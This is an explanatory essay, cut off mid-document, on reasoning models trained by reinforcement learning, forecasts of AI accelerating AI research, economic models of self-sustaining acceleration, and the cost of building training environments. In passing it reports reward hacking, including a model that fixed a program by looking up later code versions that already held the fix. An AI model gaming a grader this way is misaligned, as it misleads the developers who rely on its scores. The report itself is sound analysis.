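# Reasoning Models as a Means of Speeding Up AI Research and Extending Reinforcement Learning to New Domains

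## Training by graded attempts, and the forecast built on it

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Developers produce one by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI announced the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024, and Google and several Chinese laboratories followed within months.

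These models improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. From this, some forecasters concluded that a model that programs well might help its developers train the next model sooner and in more fields, and that the next model would help more. They reasoned that much of AI research is programming, as is much of the work of preparing reinforcement learning for a new field. By December 2026 there is a good deal of evidence on whether this is happening, but weighing it takes some knowledge of how the training works.

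### From eight attempts to one update

Training of this kind needs an environment and a grader. The environment consists of the tasks, the actions the model may take, and the tools and data available to it. It is little more than a list of problems for school mathematics, but may be a whole code base with a terminal for a programming agent. The grader is the program or model that scores each attempt to supply the reward.

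Before reasoning models, the grader was usually a second neural network that predicted which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one open model was trained, replaced that network with a function that checks whether the answer is correct, and named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a unit test or comparing the answer with a known one.

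Suppose the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes eight attempts. Two reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, which the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, each attempt then receives its own reward minus the mean:

- each pass: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
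- each failure: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The training software raises the probability of every word fragment in the two passing attempts, with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, with a weight of 0.25. The most widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, here 0.43, which gives weights of +1.73 and −0.58. The grader does not mark which steps of a passing attempt helped, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a careful check. But over many thousands of problems, careful checks appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, so the model learns to check more.

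If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every attempt scores 0 − 0, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, all *G* attempts get the same result with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight attempts, that is about 10% for a problem the model solves one time in four, and about 66% for a problem it solves one time in twenty. They then applied this to 215,608 mathematics problems with previously recorded success rates for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. At eight attempts each, 44% of the problems would teach that model nothing, and at 64 attempts 17% still would.

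So a task has to be at the right difficulty for the model in training as well as gradable, and the right difficulty changes as the model learns. When Bay and Yearick simulated a training run, the share of useless groups rose towards one because the simulated learner had mastered most of the problems. Their learner was a toy and not a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to language models. Somebody therefore has to keep supplying harder tasks. This matters a good deal for the forecast, because part of the help models give with making tasks goes into replacing those that have become too easy for better models.

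The fullest open account of such training at scale is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started with an ordinary language model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. DeepSeek graded the attempts by simple rules, comparing final answers in mathematics with the known ones and running code for programming contests against prepared tests. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, with passages in which it went back over its own work. The ordinary model could already solve some problems because it had learned from text that included mathematics and code, and without those first successes there would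 have been nothing to reinforce.

### What o3 was, and what came after it

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, released it on 16 April 2025, and has since withdrawn it from ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* listed the announced scores as 96.7% on AIME 2024, 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified (a test of repairing real software faults) and 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of research-grade problems on which earlier models had scored 2%.

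The last figure should be treated with caution, because Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, got about 10% when it tested the released o3, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* (2025) reported. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the results may differ because OpenAI used more computing power or better supporting software for each answer, or because the two organizations used different subsets of the problems.

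The evidence from programming is firmer and includes the comparison that impressed forecasters most. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For o1-ioi, engineers split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups with a tuned formula and submitted the best 50. It scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. An o3 checkpoint, tested later on the same problems, was given each whole problem in one prompt. OpenAI generated about a thousand attempts and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. It scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal line of roughly 360. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1 was rated 1673, o1-ioi with its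 engineered procedure 2214, and o3 without such a procedure 2724.

OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had produced the useful strategies by itself. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared its output with that of the fast one, a step nobody had programmed. The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese also attributed o3's lead over o1 to more reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. When o3 was released, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had used ten times more computing power for reinforcement learning and still saw clear gains.

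The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 is imperfect because the o3 checkpoint had more training and fresher data. Nobody tried the elaborate selection procedure on o3 either, though it had added about 400 Codeforces points to o1-ioi and might still have helped. The result does support the idea that a general training recipe can outperform methods designed by experts in a field with good graders. If that holds elsewhere, a new field would need tasks and graders more than a new method.

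Newer models have since superseded o3. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI has responded with a new test, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. AI systems must prove or disprove, on a fixed budget, 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of the then-current Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and overall but behind it in software engineering, the skill the forecast depends on most.

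The time systems spend working on a task has grown even more than their scores. OpenAI's Noam Brown told Stanford students in 2026 that o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while current systems, with supporting software around the model, work for days or weeks (Brown, *RL for LLMs*).

### The forecast in four premises

The idea dates to the day OpenAI announced o3, when the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter that such models would soon speed up AI research, and that outsiders had not yet had the time or the training methods to bring them into other domains (Interconnects, *OpenAI's o3* (2024)). He left open whether better reasoning would be much use where nobody can verify the answers.

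Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expanded the argument in February 2025. He pointed out that AI research happens entirely on computers, has measurable results and is slowed by software engineering, which makes it the kind of work that reinforcement learning improves. He also expected the method to reach fields such as business strategy, but more slowly, because the rewards there are noisier.

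Laid out step by step, the forecast runs:

1. Reinforcement learning brings strong performance wherever a grader can score attempts reliably and the tasks are of suitable difficulty.
2. Building environments and graders for a new field is mostly a matter of coding and judgement.
3. Reasoning models can do much of that coding and judging.
4. Better models therefore bring more fields within reach, and they also speed up AI research as a whole, so that still better models arrive sooner.

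The last step combines two effects that can occur separately. One is domain extension, which means making reinforcement learning work in a field that lacked adequate environments or graders, such as contract drafting. The other is a general acceleration of research. A company can extend training to contracts by paying lawyers to write tasks and marking schemes, without help from AI or any change in its pace of research. It can also use a model to find faults in its training code, and so get every later model sooner, without extending training to a new field. The two effects occur together when the new field is AI research itself. In one such environment, the model might have to make a training program run faster and be rewarded for the measured speed. Learning to do this directly speeds up research, whereas learning to draft contracts does little for the next training run.

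It follows that evidence for one part of the forecast can be quite weak evidence for another.

Whether performance follows the grader can be tested by training a model with a reward in one field and comparing how its scores change there and elsewhere. DeepSeek's stage-by-stage results are a small test of this kind. A stage devoted mainly to reasoning raised the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its score on one test of general helpfulness rose only from 50.1 to 55.8 and on another fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added a reward from a network trained to predict preferences, and the same two helpfulness scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. In both stages, the model improved at what the reward targeted. But the examples used to train the preference network came from a judging prompt borrowed from one of the two tests, so the model may partly have learned to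 please that style of judge. DeepSeek also limited the preference reward to the last 400 steps because longer use encouraged reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task.

People who have brought reinforcement learning into a new field could say whether coding and judgement are really most of the work, based on how they spent their time and what held them up. DeepSeek's experience is mixed evidence. Guo and colleagues thought an environment for using search engines and calculators would not be hard to build. But they had done little large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering, because each attempt took too long to evaluate, and they had no dependable reward for writing. Faster coding helps with slow evaluation and perhaps with the lack of a dependable reward. It would help much less in a field where grading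 an attempt requires a clinical trial.

Evidence that models can build training environments has to come from experiments in which one model writes the tasks or the grader, a second model trains on them, and the experimenters measure the second model on tests that neither model helped create. An environment's appearance is weak evidence of its quality, because a grader with a loophole can look good until a model trains against it. OpenAI's olympiad work gave an early hint that models could do some of this building. The model behind o1-ioi wrote programs that generated test inputs and other programs that checked whether those inputs were valid, and OpenAI kept an input only if at least three quarters of the checkers passed it. The model was in effect writing part of a grader. But people had designed the procedure, its output was used to select answers rather than to train a model, and programming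 is the field where this is easiest.

The two effects in the final step require different evidence. If training extends to new domains, the list of fields in which it has worked should grow, and the human labour needed per field should shrink as models improve. Evidence of research acceleration would come from trials comparing researchers with and without AI, companies' figures on what their staff and models get done, and ultimately the pace at which capabilities rise. The forecast is about that pace, but it is the hardest evidence to interpret because companies have also been adding chips and staff. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 fell below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the forecast has to be tested on o3's successors.

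## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

Economists and forecasters use a few simple equations, mostly borrowed from economic growth theory, to separate AI's contribution to the pace of research from that of extra chips and staff. Nearly all the disagreement is about which numbers to put in the equations, and the answers are very sensitive to that choice.

### The research equation

The usual measure of progress is effective compute, *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is software efficiency, which comes from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *T*.

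It is uncertain how much of the growth in effective compute comes from better software and how much from more training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent treatment, lists estimates of software progress that range from under threefold to tenfold a year, and of growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Software supplies about 42% of the growth in effective compute if it improves threefold a year, and about 60% if it improves tenfold. Forecasters tend to assume a slightly larger share, between a half and two-thirds.

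Software efficiency itself comes from research, and the standard equation for it is:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *F*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

Here *θ* is a constant and *F* is research effort, which combines labour *L* with experiment compute *E*, the computing power used to test ideas. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* represents diminishing returns. As *A* rises and researchers use up the easy ideas, the same effort produces less growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same form to technology in general, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. It also considers a more pessimistic model in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number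 of researchers, so going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would raise growth by only a third.

Labour and compute can combine in several ways. In the Cobb-Douglas form, *F* = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1−*a*). If *a* is 0.5, four times the labour doubles research effort, and so does four times the compute. The constant-elasticity form is more general:

*F* = [*a* × *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *E*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), measures how easily one input replaces the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where *σ* equals 1. When *σ* is above 1, plentiful labour can largely replace compute. When *σ* is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps output, however much labour is added.

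### When acceleration sustains itself

Suppose that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does, and that the company stops buying chips. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with *a* at 0.5 and *λ* at 1, twice the labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.5, or 1.41. But the doubling also makes further ideas harder to find, by a factor of 2^*β*. If *β* is 0.3, that factor is 1.23, so growth speeds up by about 15% with every doubling. If *β* is 1, the factor is 2, and growth slows by 29% with every doubling. Growth keeps accelerating when *a* × *λ* is greater than *β*.

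Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" roughly as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They avoid the better-known phrase "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to fully autonomous growth (METR, 2026).

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, a research institute, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that a runaway was plausible in the software-only case once AI could do all the research. Historical data do not settle whether returns are high enough for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, among others, as finding that past software progress would not have sustained its own acceleration without AI labour. With AI labour included, the answer is less clear, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*,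 describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed across fields.

The loop can also matter while people still do much of the research. For that case Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

- the growth in software efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they set at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks
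- the number of ECI points that better software brings, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in effective compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling

Nobody has measured the middle quantity well. For the product to reach 1, each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. The economists roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%, which is below that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported being four times as productive with a later model, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point.

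I would not lean on that verdict, and METR itself calls the calibration "very loose".

 

If software has been improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their list, the first quantity rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% gain would exceed. But the 9% should also be corrected downward. When staff get four times as much done, research effort grows less than fourfold, because experiment compute has not grown with it. With a labour exponent of 0.5, effort only doubles, and the gain is a little over 4% a point. With both changes, the gain is again below the threshold. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

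*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes rapid progress from self-sustaining acceleration. It defines a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which research gets harder. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, while its effects die away if the number is below 1. A company can make rapid progress with a number below 1, for example by buying chips, and it can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. A measured doubling of pace, such as METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026, is therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold the company is on.

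### From a doubled pace to the labour behind it

A doubled pace implies something about labour uplift, the factor by which researchers without AI would have to be sped up to get as much done as they do with it.

Suppose software supplies half of ordinary growth and training compute the other half. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to be three times as fast to double total growth (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If software supplies two-thirds, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Labour has to rise by a larger factor than software progress, because experiment compute has not sped up either. In the Cobb-Douglas form, making software progress *x* times as fast takes *x*^(1/*a*) times the labour. The table gives the uplift needed to double the overall pace.

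| Software's share of growth | Software must go | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.55 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times as fast | 39 | 9 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 times as fast | 21 | 6.25 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, responds to the fourfold figure that Anthropic published with its model Mythos Preview. He uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, with two-thirds of progress coming from software. Under these assumptions, four times the labour makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and the overall pace about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt doubted the premise and guessed that the uplift was 1.55 times, which by the same formula raises the overall pace by about 18%. He also found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible,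 and the table shows how much the results depend on the choice of exponents.

Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt thought this estimate was much too high and asked the company to publish its reasoning. The estimate is close to the 39 in the table, so it would make sense if experiments matter far more than labour and software supplies half of progress.

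In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, applied the calculation to METR's finding about Anthropic. She estimated that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Treating labour and experiment compute as equally important, she squared the range to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She then raised her estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring continues at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She noted that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

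Cotra's allowance for harder ideas may be too small. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research inputs used to triple every year and that this was just enough to keep software growth steady. At 2.5 times the old pace, six months bring 15 months' worth of progress, and ideas become as hard to find as they would have been after 15 months at the old pace. Staff and chips have had only six months to grow, so AI has to make up nine months of missing growth in research effort, a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3. With a labour exponent of 0.5, that takes 5.2 times as much labour, which multiplies the original 6.25 to give about 32. With an exponent of 0.7, the total is 12. If the faster pace has lasted six months and the uplift is 10 or 12, then either labour contributes more to research than she assumed or something besides AI labour has also sped up progress.

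Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, which is different from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten. Greenblatt calls this kind of speedup serial acceleration and considers it much more useful than multiplying the headcount by the same factor. He adds that AI doing 90% of the work is worth far less than a tenfold serial acceleration.

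### How far slow steps hold back the rest

Suppose 80% of the work in a project goes ten times as fast and the rest is unchanged. The project then takes 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. The unchanged 20% might be meetings, decisions or waiting for experiments to finish.

This arithmetic assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but when an activity starts to take less time, they usually do more of it. Thomas Kwa of METR applied this point to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that, under a range of standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, provided that the new code was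 as good and as concise as the old. In a Cobb-Douglas model where coding is half the job, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the output. As was pointed out in a discussion of Kwa's note, useful code could at most have doubled if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions and the other work had taken half of everyone's time. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the proportions are flexible, unless much of the extra code is of little use. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

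Experiment compute is a more serious obstacle than meetings, because even a clever researcher has to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers what would limit progress if cognitive labour became abundant. Most named the time it takes to run machine-learning experiments, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for computing power.

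Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Davidson, expresses the objection in the constant-elasticity form with *σ* below 1. The resulting speedups, with compute fixed and equal weight on labour and compute, are:

| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
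| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, an elasticity of substitution of 0.71 gives a speedup not much below that of Cobb-Douglas, even though it limits the speedup to 5.7 times and Cobb-Douglas sets no limit. Companies' experience so far is therefore of little use for estimating the ceiling. A low ceiling would rule out an explosion, but research could still become twice as fast.

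Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies shifted strongly towards compute, then compute and labor must be good substitutes. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion if the returns to research are also high enough.

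They then changed one assumption and used the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford as the input, because experiments may have to grow with models for their results to mean anything. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require *β* to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

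Both estimates rest on 27 observations. The paper had no direct figures for research compute, so it assumed a third of training compute at every company in every year. It warned that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed, because the assumption holds the number of experiments constant. Later work casts doubt on that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. I don't think either estimate should change anyone's view very much.

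There are several reasons to think that labour can replace at least some compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better, and try ideas at small scale first. Their equations include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. Whitfill and Wu keep this factor fixed, but if AI systems extrapolated better than people, the same chips would support more useful experiments.

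Past growth in compute and research labour is also evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between them in the simplest version of the model. Experiment compute has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, and research labour by far fewer. If the two were poor substitutes, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies still spend heavily on both. This argument doesn't rule out a low elasticity in the near-frontier version, because frontier training runs have grown too and the number of near-frontier experiments has probably changed much less.

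A related worry is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better software raises capability only until it matches the available training compute, after which further progress requires more chips. They respond that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because companies were scaling up, and might look for different ones if the supply of chips were fixed. In its summary of the paper, METR does not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

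### Where new domains enter the equations

All of this treats capability as a single number, so it can't describe an AI that gets better at programming but not at drafting contracts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also consider a version with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability produces value in the wider economy. Of the two, only narrow capability affects whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration. A company's training efficiency could in principle keep accelerating while its models improved slowly at everything that is hard to grade. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

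An acceleration can also end early if AI improves some parts of AI research much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's computation entirely, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations growth spurts, and expect the largest gains where results are easy to check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly divides research into tasks that only people can do and tasks that AI can also do, though it leaves out the compute used for experiments. In a model of that kind, extending reinforcement learning to new domains would speed up research most directly by moving tasks from the first group to the second. For example, a good training environment for diagnosing failed training runs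 could enable AI to do that task.

For other fields, environments and graders fit best under data, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate input to capability. In their equations, better models earn more revenue, and the company spends some of it on data. The forecast that began with o3 involves a more direct route, in which models build the environments themselves. The economists mention in their discussion that AI systems could help design future environments and that data for the later stages of training might be automatable, but they do not give this possibility its own term in the equations. It could matter a good deal if Beren Millidge, a researcher they cite, is right that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

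A term for environment-building would need to account for how environments differ from ordinary data. Training tasks become less useful as models master them, so if models wrote tasks twice as fast but also mastered them twice as fast, the stock of useful tasks would not grow. Environments with loopholes should not count towards that stock. The difficulty of adding a new field also varies enormously with how long it takes to grade an attempt and how many hours of expert work the grader needs, and no elasticity in these mathematical models captures this.

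## Interviews and case reports on adding a new domain

Most public information about the work of building environments comes from the people who sell them and the researchers who buy them. The fullest source is an early 2026 interview study by Barber and Denain, published through Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people, nine in calls and nine in writing. The interviewees worked at startups that build environments, leading laboratories, and "neolabs", newer companies such as Cursor that also train models.

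The interviewees are anonymous, and those who sell environments have a reason to say that good ones are hard to make. But researchers on the buying side made similar complaints, so the general picture is probably right.

### How builders make a task

Laboratories first choose a field, mostly for commercial reasons. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to quantify.

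The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), gives an example from office work. A boss leaves a one-line message about wanting to meet someone in Shanghai next week, and the model has to arrange the trip. To do this, it must search chats, emails and a calendar to work out who the boss means and when both are free.

To simulate an office, builders need a mail system, a calendar and a booking system with plausible contents. Some suppliers buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to fill them. When the model sends an email, the rest of the simulated office has to change accordingly. The software must restore the starting state after every attempt, and parallel attempts must not share data. Many suppliers still deliver static material in which a person has marked out one route in advance, so a model that tries another route may get no sensible response.

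Then somebody has to define success. A message confirming that the email went out isn't enough, because the model may have sent it to the wrong person or left out the attachment. Whether the trip is well planned is a matter of judgement, so experts break that judgement down into a list of criteria called a rubric. Huxiu reports that some rubrics have 40 or 50 items and a few have more than 100.

The task also has to be the right difficulty for the model in training. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, compared with 27% of groups of 64, so a minimum this low makes sense only with large groups. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the builders can't rule that out until a second expert solves it blind.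 One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

The last step is to look for exploits. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. In one known exploit, a model that was supposed to fix a program looked up later versions of the code, which already contained the fix. A founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Laboratories then train a model on what they have bought, find out what it still can't do, and order more.

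### Prices and quality

Barber and Denain's figures include an estimate for simple websites from Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*:

- a copy of a simple website: about $20,000
- a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program: around $300,000
- one task with its grader: usually $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 for complex software engineering
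- exclusive rights: four to five times the ordinary price

These prices give a rough idea of how much a model that writes code could save. Suppose a laboratory buys a $300,000 copy of Slack and 500 tasks to go with it, which would usually cost between $100,000 and $1 million in total. If a model wrote all the software for free, the project's cost would fall by three quarters with the cheapest tasks, but by less than a quarter with the most expensive ones.

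The rest is largely expert time. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $2,000 buys five hours of a lawyer's work and leaves nothing to pay for checking it. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, a market survey by the investor Wing, likewise found that code rarely limits the strongest builders, and that judgement, data quality and the speed of research matter more.

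One training team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite capable in a specialized field. If each example were a task at the American prices, a field would cost between $2 million and $200 million. That range is too wide for budgeting, but it explains why laboratories talk about billions of dollars.

Bad tasks can also waste computing power. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute per task during training, or $7.50 for each of 320 attempts. The company sells environments, so it benefits if customers believe this figure. Others estimate that an attempt costs between ten cents and a dollar, which would reduce the total to between $32 and $320. If Mechanize is right, a laboratory that saves money on tasks may lose more in wasted compute, but at the lower estimates the task itself is usually the larger expense, and there is more to gain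 from making tasks cheaply.

Interviewees agreed that the hardest part is making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. A neolab researcher worried about how to stop contractors from handing the work to a language model. A researcher at a laboratory complained that too many sellers "vibe code a buggy website", letting a model write it with little checking, and that many useless environments exist as a result. This complicates the forecast, because models have made environments cheaper to produce, but some of what they produce is worthless and buyers now pay people to keep it out.

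Checking is difficult even in programming, where graders work best. OpenAI stopped using the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, and Huxiu reports that 59.4% of 138 tasks examined had substantial faults. Those 138 may not be typical of the whole set, but they had these faults even though many people had already used and inspected the test, and few private environments get that much scrutiny. Huxiu also found that buyers had become stricter. They now compare training runs with and without a purchased batch of data, and have blacklisted some suppliers.

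### Deep Research

OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, is an early example of a laboratory extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. It searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. Isa Fulford, who led the product with Josh Tobin, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that the work began about a year earlier, when OpenAI's reasoning models were doing well in mathematics and science. She built the first demonstration with two colleagues. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, the team had already seen some of the training in mathematics and science carry over to other fields, and wondered what would happen if they trained directly on things users do.

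OpenAI wrote at the launch of deep research that it had used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1. The team gave an early version of o3 a browser and a tool for running Python code. It did have to build new data, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes browsing datasets with tasks of varying openness. Some tasks had a known answer, and others came with a rubric. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or rubric.

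Tobin called the datasets' high quality one of the "hidden keys to success". At an earlier startup he had built agents the usual way, with programmers laying out the steps and a language model making choices at some of them. Such agents soon failed in real use because nobody could foresee every situation. As with o3 and the programming olympiad, training on the task itself worked better than a human-designed procedure.

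So a small group with an existing method extended reinforcement learning to a new kind of work in about a year. This is good evidence that a new field needs tasks and graders more than a new algorithm. But browsing was a favourable choice, because OpenAI could use the existing web instead of building a copy, and an obscure fact can take hours to find but only seconds to check.

It is much weaker evidence on how much labour the extension took, or whether models reduced it. The system card describes the training in three paragraphs, without giving the number of tasks, the cost, the amount of compute or the grader's error rate. It also does not mention who wrote the tasks or whether a model helped. *Agents Go Deep* noted at the time that OpenAI had not released detailed information. Fulford credited both the browsing training and the underlying o3 for the result but gave no figures for either,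 so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new tasks added.

Tobin expected the same recipe to work for a wide range of jobs, and said that models were now ready to be tuned for any use "that you can define a reward function for". Most of the difficulty described in the interviews is in defining that function.

More recently, Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks and grade models, described a legal environment that the company built with lawyers from top firms. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he reported dramatic gains on legal tasks from modest amounts of compute. Foody was selling the product, and any successful training would be expected to improve performance on tasks like those used in training, so the gains do not show that the model became better at legal work in general.

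A project like this can take a lot of expert labour. For one test suite, Mercor had 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience spend five to ten days constructing simulated firms, according to Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*. If each worked the full time, that is 1,280 to 2,560 days of work, or roughly five to ten working years. Dagher wants the United States to restrict sales of such data to China and so has some reason to stress how hard the data is to replace, but the head count is a matter of fact.

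### What laboratories spend

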